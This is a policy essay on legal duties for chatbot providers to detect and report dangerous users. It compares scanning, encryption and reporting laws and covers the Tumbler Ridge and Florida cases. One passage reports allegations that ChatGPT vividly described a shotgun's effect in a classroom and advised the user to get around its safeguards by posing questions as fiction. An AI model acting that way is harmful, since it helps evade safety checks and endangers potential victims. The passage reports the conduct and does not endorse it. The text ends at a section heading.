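# Can governments require AI systems to report their users? Lessons from client-side scanning, chat control and encryption backdoors

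## Scanning, encryption and reporting: the terms of the debate

A reporting mandate for artificial intelligence would legally require chatbot providers to look for dangerous conversations and pass them to the authorities. Its core provision might read, "A provider of a conversational AI service shall detect conversations that indicate a serious risk of violence, and shall report them to the police." Legislators would have to judge that wording before voting on it, courts might have to judge it afterwards, and compliance teams would have to decide how to implement it with software and staff.

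AI companies already report some users to the authorities voluntarily. In September 2026, Florida authorities arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, detected messages about attacking a sheriff's office and contacted them. In June 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) uses the term "proactive referral" for a company's decision to tell the authorities about a user's conversation when nobody has requested it. A mandate would legally require companies to make such reports.

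Arguments about requiring AI systems to report their users draw on three older disputes: Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on iPhones for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the EU's 2022 proposal that critics call "chat control", and the long quarrel over encryption backdoors. None of them was about chatbots, and each concerned a different point on the path that data takes from one person to another. This section uses two examples to illustrate that path, a photo on somebody's phone and the message "By Friday they will all be very sorry."

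### Encryption, and two ways around it

Suppose someone sends a photo and a message to a friend through an app with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (Alsop, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual mechanism. Each phone keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Calculations with these paired keys are slow, so the phones use them only to agree on a one-time session key, which then encrypts the photo and the message by a faster method. The company that runs the app relays the encrypted data but has no key to decrypt it. The company still learns who wrote to whom and when, because the encryption covers only the content. Spyware on either phone can also copy the text when it is displayed on the screen.

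A lot of everyday encryption, including the kind chatbots normally use, is weaker than this. It protects data on the way to a company's servers, where the company decrypts it on arrival.

A backdoor (officials tend to prefer the term "exceptional access") is a means built into a secure system that lets the authorities read content they otherwise could not. One example is a spare key held by the company. The usual objection, which Alsop and colleagues repeat, is that criminals and foreign states can also exploit an entrance made for the police.

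In client-side scanning, software on the phone checks a photo before the app encrypts it, and flags the photo if it matches something on a list. The encryption itself is unchanged. Alsop and colleagues liken the scanning to someone reading your letters before you seal the envelope.

Client-side scanning does not technically break end-to-end encryption, as *When PETs misbehave* (2023) concedes before arguing that the practice violates privacy all the same. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers, argues that encryption is moot if software has already searched the message, and that scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. On the other side, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) accepts that scanning carries social risks but denies that they are unprecedented or that they rule it out in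 every setting. It also holds that scanning partly serves the phone's owner, for instance by blocking abuse images that a stranger sends or by warning a child who is about to share a picture of herself.

Some of this disagreement is about who receives the alert. A warning that stays on the phone resembles antivirus software, which serves the user. Abelson and colleagues reply that their objections apply no matter who receives the alert, because the search capability is on the device either way. Regardless, the case for on-device warnings gives little support to a police-reporting mandate, because the alerts it requires leave the user's control by definition.

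### Matching a photo, classifying a sentence

The photo and the message also require different detectors. For the photo, a service can compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image. The service then compares this fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It never has to store the images themselves, which are illegal to possess in many countries.

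In the United States such lists come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and online companies and makes them available to law enforcement. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counted 21.3 million reports that year, all but about 170,000 from companies.

NCMEC analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the organisation's list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to receive them. Hash matching finds only material that has already been catalogued, or close copies of it, so it misses new images and videos.

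Detecting new material requires a classifier, a program that estimates whether something belongs to a category. Engineers train it on examples of harmful and harmless content, then use it to classify photos or sentences that nobody has seen before. Only a classifier could assess the eight-word message, because no organisation could list every sentence that might precede a shooting. The message might come from a man with a rifle, a screenwriter, or an accountant who has found fraud and is about to send her report.

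Cruder text scanning counts suspicious words. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of some 5,000 terms for drugs and guns, including slang, that the EU police agency Europol was using in 2021. They predicted that scanning everyone's phone for these terms would flag law-abiding hunters, gun collectors and writers. Detection has since improved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists reasoning models among its monitoring tools, along with classifiers, blocklists and hash matching. A reasoning model can assess a whole conversation instead of just matching words such as "rifle". Better software will clear a screenwriter more often, but it still can't supply facts that the user never typed.

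Both methods make mistakes, and two measures of their accuracy are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items or users that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items or users that were flagged correctly. When what a detector looks for is very rare, most of its reports can be wrong even if it flags only a tiny share of innocent items or users.

The mistakes also differ in how easily a human reviewer can correct them. A reviewer who opens a wrongly matched photo can see that it shows, for example, a beach holiday, and dismiss the match. A wrongly flagged message is harder to dismiss because the reviewer has little more information than the classifier had.

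### What happens to a message typed into a chatbot

Suppose the phone's owner now types the same eight words into a chatbot. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that most commercial AI systems process what users write as unencrypted text. They do this because the model runs on the company's computers and needs the words to produce an answer. The company then stores the conversation, and its automated systems and sometimes its staff can read it.

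OpenAI has outlined its own procedure. Automated systems scan all use of the service for signs of harmful activity. When they flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review the exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or look further. OpenAI investigates more deeply when a case suggests serious real-world harm, and notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". How OpenAI handled the eight-word message would depend almost entirely on what else the user had written that week.

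In this process, a separate monitoring system flags content and employees decide whether to report it, so the chatbot itself does not alert anyone. The alternative is model-level reporting, in which the AI model decides whether to alert someone, and it has its own problems.

Cheon and colleagues divide the route a user's words take into conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use, and ask what changes for the user at each stage. In conversation, the user writes to get an answer. At detection the same words become evidence of risk, at review a stranger reads them, at referral the police receive them, and in subsequent use a prosecutor may base a charge on them. Each change can seem modest compared with the one before it, but the total change is very large. The division is useful for reading a bill, since a clause may regulate referral carefully but leave subsequent use unrestricted.

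Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five providers' data practices and concluded that people typically cannot tell who may have access to their conversations. In the study's second part, published in June 2026, he adds that the criteria for police referrals, the number of referrals and their error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. He also points out that the law treats a chat as an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a doctor's consulting room.

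### Which of the old objections carry over

The objection that scanning breaks encryption does not apply directly to an ordinary chatbot, because the user is writing to the company itself, not to a third person through end-to-end encryption. Supporters of a mandate therefore have a stronger case than advocates of phone scanning had. Nothing needs to be installed on users' devices, and some companies already have monitoring systems and reviewers. Supporters can fairly ask why a company that has read an alarming conversation should be free not to report it.

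That advantage lasts only as long as companies can read the chats, and some are building products whose chats they cannot read. De Mello Barreto points to models that run on the user's own device and to homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware designed to prevent Meta from reading them. Christakis observes that a provider that cannot see a conversation also cannot intervene to prevent harm. A law that required detection in such a product would force Meta to build a backdoor, scan chats on the user's phone or withdraw the product, which would revive the whole encryption dispute.

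Other objections to scanning do not depend on encryption. The objection about errors may well be stronger for chatbots than for photo matching, because a mandate covering violence would require systems to judge sentences and intentions, with no catalogue to match them against. Function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the approved one, is also a concern. Abelson and colleagues expected that scanning built for abuse images would soon lead to court orders about revenge pornography and then to copyright lawsuits. Widening a phone's search from photos to text at least requires a software update, whereas an engineer can add a category on a company's own servers without changing anyone's device, and outsiders may never find out.

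Another objection is to compulsory surveillance. Companies have scanned uploads on their servers for years, under rules that customers accept when they register. Abelson and colleagues write that this scanning does not usually reach material that only one person can see, because people now share pictures by sending links to files in the cloud. A chatbot conversation, by contrast, involves only the user and the company. Abelson and colleagues propose treating a system as private if its makers intend it as a private space, wherever its computers are. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and companies that announce their monitoring could answer that they never intended full privacy. Still, people use chatbots much as they use diaries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, gives the example of someone asking how to escape an abusive relationship. It argues that the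 government needs a warrant for chat logs and that people would stop asking such questions without privacy protection.

How much a law compels providers depends on whether it allows them to report, requires them to report what they find, or requires them to search. US law already allows a provider to tell the police about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but leaves the choice to the provider. A reporting duty removes that choice once the provider has found something. Under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, online companies must report CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it, and Souras, in testimony to Congress for NCMEC, notes that a 2024 amendment added child sex trafficking and online enticement. The statute does not require companies to look for any of this. The imaginary bill would, because it includes the word "detect". Without that word, a company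 could comply by never reading any chats.

### The questions for any mandate

A bill of this kind can fail at nine points. It makes sense to examine its wording first and its constitutionality last, because a court can only test a duty that is clearly defined.

1. What exactly would the law require: searching, reporting, keeping records, or some mixture of these?
2. When must a provider tell the police, and how certain does it have to be about the danger?
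3. Where would the detection run, on the company's servers or on the user's device, as in Apple's plan?
4. Can users fool the detector or avoid it by moving to another service, and can a government turn it to new purposes?
5. Could the AI model do the reporting by itself, and would anyone want it to?
6. How many of the reports would be wrong, and who would read them all?
7. Who may order a search, and may the order cover everyone or only suspects? The EU has fought over this since 2022.
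8. If the law demands access to conversations that a company cannot now read, can anyone keep that access to its intended users?
9. Would the US Constitution allow the government to make a private company search on its behalf?

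## What exactly would the law require?

Politicians who call for "mandatory reporting" by AI companies could mean very different laws. Existing laws, bills and proposals suggest seven possibilities. A law could make a company publish its rules for contacting the police, permit it to disclose information in an emergency, or make it report what it happens to find. It could also make the company keep records, interrupt dangerous conversations, search every conversation for dangerous ones, or build a reporting function into the product. These are listed roughly from lightest to heaviest, judged by how much a company would have to change its service. Users might rank them differently, since most people would rather have a chatbot interrupt them than report them.

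### Reports about the system, reports about the user

Some AI reporting laws barely concern users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days about "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a deadline of 72 hours. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which went to a state Senate committee in February, would have the attorney general set up a channel for developers, large chatbot providers and the public to report safety incidents.

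Reports like these describe a failure of the company's own product. The company can usually write one without naming a user or reading everybody's chats first. If the report is mistaken, engineers and officials lose some time, but the police don't go to an innocent person's home. De Mello Barreto sees this advantage in the incident-reporting clause of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The clause would have created a central record of incidents without directly obliging companies to monitor their users. The privacy objections to user reporting therefore have little force here, although companies can still object to the cost or to revealing trade secrets.

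Careless drafting can erase the distinction between reporting incidents and reporting users. If a man plans a shooting with a chatbot's help, the shooting is a user's crime and may also be an incident involving the model. A bill that defined "incident" to include users' threats would therefore require developers to report users, even if it called this incident reporting. Even under SB 53, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement agency.

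### Publishing the criteria

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the proposed Safe Social Media Act, is the most detailed text on chatbots and the police. It had its first reading on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge killings. The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require every regulated chatbot provider to send it a "digital safety plan". The plan would have to describe "the criteria and processes, if any, that the operator applies" in deciding whether to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another force that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the forces that received them and the circumstances of each.

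Because of the words "if any", a company without criteria can comply by saying so. The Commission would have to consult the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner, then issue guidelines on when a provider "should notify" the RCMP. But the bill does not list following those guidelines among chatbot providers' duties.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist welcomes this restraint in *Everything All At Once*. He argues that compulsory reporting of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance, and that companies should first have to disclose their policies. It is less certain how much the public would learn, because the published version of a plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification, and the company may remove trade secrets. No clause requires a count of mistaken notifications, although the Commission could add this requirement by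 regulation. Without that count, a company that reported 500 people, 490 of them harmless, would publish the same figure as one that reported 500 dangerous people.

The bill postpones the question of compulsory reporting. The minister must have the Act reviewed within three years of the review clause taking effect, and every five years after that. The resulting report must recommend whether to require operators to notify the police. The minister has a year after the review ends to present the report, so Parliament might wait four years or more for the first recommendation.

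Regulations would settle many other matters, including how many users a chatbot must have before the law applies to it. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, counts dozens of such gaps and mentions one MP's claim that filling them would make the bill 1,500 pages long. The bill itself defines a chatbot service broadly, as a system "capable of" simulating a sustained human-like relationship, whatever its purpose. Geist concludes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all qualify. The bill excludes private messaging on social media and other online services, but the clause does not mention chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* presents this exclusion as a privacy safeguard.

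The bill is not yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. The main disputes so far are about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate content, so the clauses on notifying the police may change little.

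### Permission to disclose in an emergency

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers of communication services to reveal what their customers write. As an exception, it allows a provider to alert the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

The exception protects a company that makes an honest mistake. Whether the Act covers chatbots is debatable, because Congress wrote it in 1986 for services that carry or store people's communications. If it does not cover them, the general ban on disclosure does not apply, so companies do not need the exception, and users have to rely on the company's privacy policy and other laws. A legislature could settle this by extending both the ban and the exception to chatbots, which would give users more protection than they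 can be sure of now.

### Reporting what the company finds

Under § 2258A, the US statute on child sexual abuse material, a provider must report apparent abuse material once it has actual knowledge of it. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation. The statute expressly does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material, and US courts have relied on that provision in upholding the law.

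The EU's Digital Services Act covers more than abuse material. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person". This applies whether the crime has already happened or is only likely to happen. The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor.

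If Article 18 covers chatbots, much of what campaigners in other countries are demanding is already law in the EU. The Act defines hosting as the "storage of information provided by, and at the request of" a user. A chatbot that keeps a user's conversation history stores what the user typed. But people write to a chatbot to get an answer, so storage may be incidental, and the company's own model produces half of the text. The EU adopted the Act a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and its wording does not settle whether chatbots count as hosting.

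Article 14 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity to take steps such as warning or suspending the user, keep the records and report to the relevant authorities. The duty covers any illegal activity, whether or not it endangers life, so a company can be required to report a banned political act as well as a planned murder. Other governments copying this rule would need a much narrower list of offences.

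All these duties depend on what counts as knowing. OpenAI says its software flags a conversation before an employee reads it. If the flag alone made the company "aware", the company would have to send the police a stream of unreviewed alerts. If only human reading counted, a company could reduce its legal exposure by hiring fewer readers. A law could address both problems by starting the duty at human review and setting a deadline for reviewing serious flags, but that deadline would itself regulate how the company monitors conversations.

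De Mello Barreto raises the related problem that companies that only have to report what they discover may choose not to look. This incentive is real but unlikely to be decisive for large providers, which also monitor their services to catch fraud, hacking and other abuse. It would matter more to a small company deciding whether to start monitoring, or to one deciding whether to offer a product whose contents it can read.

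### Keeping records for a later warrant

Because a pure reporting duty has this weakness, de Mello Barreto suggests policymakers consider a recordkeeping duty modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. That law requires US banks to report transactions above certain amounts and to keep records of customers' identities and transactions, but the government needs legal process to obtain the records. An AI provider would similarly keep records of certain interactions, and investigators would have to go through the courts to see them.

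De Mello Barreto's proposal is narrower than most current demands. It addresses catastrophic misuse, above all help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Automated systems would look only for indicators that the law defined in advance, and the company could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. The company would delete the records after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved them. Police could not use the records to pursue lesser crimes they came across. Independent boards would watch for function creep, and users could sue over improper access. De Mello Barreto presents these safeguards as possibilities and grants that some may prove unnecessary.

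This approach is attractive because a judge decides whether the state may see a conversation, and no moderator has to judge whether somebody is dangerous. But records mostly help once the police suspect someone or after a crime has taken place, so they would do little to stop an attacker nobody had heard of.

The comparison with banks is also weaker than it seems, because a law can set a dollar threshold for transfers, but conversations have no equivalent measure. To keep only the dangerous conversations, a provider must first search for them, so the narrow version of the proposal is partly a duty to search. A provider could avoid searching by keeping every conversation, but it would then hold an archive of people's private thoughts, exposed to hackers and future subpoenas.

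The recordkeeping duties in current laws and pending bills apply to material a company has already found. A US provider that reports CSAM must preserve the contents of the report for a year. Bill C-34 would require social media services to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it and then, in most cases, destroy it. The bill has no equivalent requirement for chatbots.

### Interrupting the conversation

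Section 51 of C-34 is Canada's direct response to threats typed into a chatbot. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user". It must then direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and offers contact with a person. Geist calls this requirement, which does not involve the police, the "direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge".

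US states have taken much the same route, mostly to address suicide. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, bars a "companion chatbot" from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol for suicidal content, including referral to a crisis line. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without any information that identifies users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). All twelve enacted laws in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* require such protocols, but only Connecticut and Rhode Island extend them to harming others or to imminent violence. In Colorado, the official summary of the General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* specifies that nothing in the act requires an operator to disclose confidential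 information.

Interruption has the advantage that it happens while the person is still typing, and an error does little harm, since the screenwriter only has to dismiss a helpline number. But it depends on the user's cooperation. Someone who has decided to kill can close the window, and nobody who could stop him will have learned anything. Draft rules for human-like AI services, published by China's internet regulator in December 2025, addressed this by involving other people. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a member of staff would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

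C-34 requires a chatbot to interrupt threats, which it can't do without recognising them. Section 12 states that nothing in the bill requires an operator "to proactively search content" in order to identify harmful content. The two provisions are compatible if the model itself recognises the threats. It already processes every message to produce an answer, so it can break off without a separate scan, a stored alert or a human reader. But penalties can reach 3 per cent of global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, so a cautious company may well add a monitoring system to prove that its interruptions work. The company would then have a list of users who had made threats, which a later law could require it to report.

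Section 52 also obliges providers to take any measures that regulations prescribe "to address situations" in which users express such intentions, and the Commission writes those regulations. A future Commission might argue that notifying the police is one such measure. But a court might read section 52 narrowly, because the bill leaves a duty to notify for a later review to consider. If Parliament wants to keep that decision for itself, it could add a sentence to the bill saying so.

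### Searching

The clearest example of a search duty for chatbots is California's AB 1988, which Assemblymember Pellerin introduced in 2026. It would have required operators to "implement a system for monitoring and detecting credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The system would have had to assess context, not just keywords. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and displayed a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have paused the conversation until a human moderator had read the statement in context and documented a decision.

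Even this bill did not require operators to call the police. Each operator had to publish a policy, which could include "notifying any appropriate contacts or authorities" as one of its steps. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because it found the definition of a companion chatbot too broad. According to the committee's analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini can also count as companions, which partly supports this objection. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) now lists the bill as inactive.

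The Future of Privacy Forum's chatbot legislation tracker is the best available check on whether any US legislature is close to requiring police reports. In late August 2026, it listed 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. Its key includes a code for emergency reporting of harm to law enforcement, but none of the bills in its table carries that code. The table mainly covers bills that have passed at least one chamber, so a proposal still in committee could contain such a duty. AI companies do face political pressure to prevent violence. In early December, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged them to expand their safeguards against people using chatbots to plan shootings, ABC News reported in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

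A law can also create a search duty through an exception. Section 12 of C-34 disclaims any duty to search, but it allows regulations to require "technological means" to stop people from uploading child sexual abuse material. This power applies to regulated services in general, including chatbots. Hash matching would be an obvious way to comply, and it is a much more limited search than reading everything people write for signs of violence. The EU's proposed detection orders would have imposed searches more openly, by requiring particular services to carry them out.

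### Building the report into the product

If a law requires a company to search its users' conversations, the company can run a monitoring system alongside the chatbot and change or remove it later. A stricter law would dictate the design of the chatbot itself. The closest US precedent is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps. It exempts "information services", a category that covers much of the internet. Under the Act, police must choose a target and obtain legal authority before a wiretap begins, whereas a chatbot's reporting system would have to identify which users to report.

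None of the laws and bills described here would require a chatbot to contact the police by itself. A demand for this becomes more likely as companies offer products whose conversations they cannot read, such as models that run entirely on the user's laptop, because only the software could then report the user.

### One message under each duty

Suppose a man types "By Friday they will all be very sorry" into a chatbot. Ten minutes later he adds that he has bought a rifle and plans to use it at his old workplace. No one at the company that runs the chatbot has seen the conversation.

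| Duty | Text to apply | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria | C-34, section 58 | Nothing about the man. If it chooses to notify the police, it includes the notification in its next plan. |
| Permission to disclose | Stored Communications Act | Nothing. If employees read the messages and believe in good faith that lives are in immediate danger, the company may call the police. |
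| Report what it finds | Digital Services Act, Article 18, if it covers chatbots | Nothing until the company becomes aware of the threat. Then it must promptly inform the authorities. |
| Keep records | De Mello Barreto's proposal | Probably nothing, because a workplace shooting is outside the catastrophic misuse he has in mind. A wider law would make the company store the chat for investigators with a warrant. |
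| Interrupt | C-34, section 51 | Stop the conversation and direct him to a crisis service with a human being. It need not tell anyone else. |
| Search | AB 1988 | Detect the threat and warn him. A moderator must read the chat only if the system detects a second credible statement within 72 hours. |
| Build in reporting | No existing text; a hypothetical law | Supply a product that can send an alert about him without waiting for an employee to find the chat. |

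The result under AB 1988 depends on whether the system classifies the first eight words as a credible threat. If it does, the message about the rifle is his second credible threat, and a moderator has to step in. If it classifies them as too vague, the rifle message gets him only a warning, and no human has to read anything unless he makes another such threat.

Under § 2258A the company would not have to report the man even after reading everything, because he has shared no abuse material. To make sure the police hear about him, a legislature would have to require the company both to search messages and to report threats of violence. It would also have to decide whether the company should report him after the first message, when it could not yet tell him from the accountant with her fraud report, or only after the second.

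## When must a provider tell the police?

A law that makes companies report dangerous users has to define how dangerous a user must be. If the threshold is too high, a company can lawfully stay silent about someone who later kills, and if it is too low, police visit novelists and people who were just venting anger. OpenAI and Anthropic each had to make this judgment without a statutory threshold, and the two cases that dominate the debate had opposite outcomes.

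### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and staff reviewed it. Employees considered alerting the police, the Wall Street Journal reported afterwards. The company suspended the account instead, and later said it had found no credible and imminent plan.

The account belonged to Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

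Sixteen days later OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The letter described the company's loosened criteria, which already allowed it to notify the police even if a user had not explicitly stated a target, a means or a time. OpenAI published the change in April. It also apologised for not alerting the Canadian authorities. Marc Miller, the minister who presented Bill C-34, still said in June that the company had "made an egregious human error", Cheng reported for Reuters.

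Cheon and colleagues point out that the account had already gone through detection and human review, so the outcome depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold for telling the police. If the company's description is accurate, its staff applied that threshold as written, and "human error" may be the wrong diagnosis.

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, joined them in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits were the result of OpenAI abandoning mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By 18 September OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Three days later the province announced its own suit, alleging that OpenAI failed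 to notify the authorities about the chats (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

Later that month, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. It had also allegedly advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If this is right, OpenAI is accountable for what ChatGPT told her as well as for not telling the police, and a police-reporting law would address only the failure to report.

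### Anthropic and the Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun. These details come from *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026), which draws on coverage of the arrest report.

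Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers because of their severity. The reviewers contacted law enforcement, and deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. On 30 September prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The charge carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

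This was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026). In one August case, OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him, according to the OECD incident summary *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026).

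In another August case, a Claude user wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic alerted San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him.

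None of this shows how accurate the companies' reports are. An arrest for a written threat proves that the police took the words seriously, but not that the writer would have acted on them. If a report does prevent a shooting, the only visible result may be an arrest like the one in Bonita Springs.

### The parts of a threshold

To find a threshold, Cheon and colleagues compared three sets of US rules that allow someone to disclose private information to prevent harm: the HIPAA health-privacy rules, the emergency exception for communications providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They used these to construct eight criteria, and graded each as "required", "presumptive" or "recommended" according to how strictly a company should have to meet it. A company may depart from a presumptive criterion only under narrow exceptions that it has published in advance.

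**Severity** is required, because all three sets of rules reserve disclosure for serious harm. The Tumbler Ridge and Florida conversations would presumably meet this test, but so would conversations about the plots of most crime novels. The test excludes some reports that Anthropic's privacy policy permits, since that policy covers serious harm "to any person or to property". Under a mandate with the same wording, a company might have to report a man for threatening to wreck his neighbour's car.

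**Imminence** is harder. A strict test explains why OpenAI didn't contact the police in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. The Florida woman's first message passes the test if a reviewer takes it literally, but she was still messaging Claude twenty hours later. What people write about timing is weak evidence of when they will act, and someone carefully planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot the date. An imminence test will therefore tend to catch impulsive people and miss patient ones. It also makes little sense unless the company has a deadline for reporting. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the threat and the call.

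An **identifiable target** makes a report more useful because the police know whom to protect. The Florida messages, for example, named a sheriff's office. But someone may decide to attack a school before choosing which one, and a rule that required an identifiable target would leave that person unreported. For this reason, Cheon and colleagues make both imminence and target presumptive requirements. Their proposal departs on imminence from the three sets of rules they compare, which all require it in some form.

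Their exception allows the company to report without a date or a target if a conversation shows concrete preparation, such as obtaining a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer confirms both an intention to attack and a realistic possibility of doing so. The Florida woman's new gun, if it existed, would count as preparation. Buying a gun is legal and common, so the purchase matters only because of what she had written the day before. The police can check whether she bought one far more easily than Anthropic can.

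Cheon and colleagues cite Tumbler Ridge as a reason for this exception, but it might not have covered the case. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan. Unless the conversations from June 2025 described preparations, a company following the proposed rule would still not have told the police.

A **person must also decide** whether to report a user, and at both companies a person did. Reviewers can recognise a joke or a short story from the surrounding conversation, and someone is then responsible for the decision. But in June 2025, human review did not lead to a report.

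Police also need enough information to make their own judgment. *The American Prospect* reports that Anthropic refused to show San Francisco officers the user's messages, citing internal policy. Withholding messages protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the police relying on the company's description of a threat. Cheon and colleagues suggest what seems a better compromise, in which the provider sends relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details, and officers must use legal process to get anything more.

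**Self-harm** should be handled separately. HIPAA allows disclosure of suicide risk to the police, but Cheon and colleagues recommend crisis support or emergency services instead. Suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions, and they cite research showing that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. If a user threatens to kill his family and then himself, they would have the provider report the threat against the family to the police and direct the user to crisis support for the suicide risk.

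The table applies five possible thresholds to the two main cases, using what is public about the conversations.

| The provider must report when the user | Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Florida, September 2026 | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes about serious violence | Report | Report | Police receive fiction, jokes and venting |
| has a credible and imminent plan | No report, by OpenAI's account | Report, if reviewers believe her | Misses patient planners |
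| poses an imminent threat to an identifiable target | No report, by OpenAI's account | Report, if reviewers believe her | Also misses attackers who name nobody |
| intends an attack and has made concrete preparations | Probably no report | Report, because of the gun | Misses people who keep preparations to themselves; catches some who boast |
| has done enough for the company to ban the account over violence | Report | Probably report | Includes many people who broke only the company's rules |

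All of these rules would probably cover the Florida woman, but only the two loosest clearly cover the Tumbler Ridge case. A legislature that wants to be sure of catching the next case like Tumbler Ridge therefore has to accept reports about many people whose messages look less alarming than the Florida woman's.

Requiring companies to call the police whenever they ban a user for violence would give them a reason to ban fewer people. Companies can ban someone on weak evidence because the user loses access to only one product and can go elsewhere. The appeal of linking reports to bans is that the company has already decided the user is too dangerous or troublesome to keep.

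### What companies tell their users

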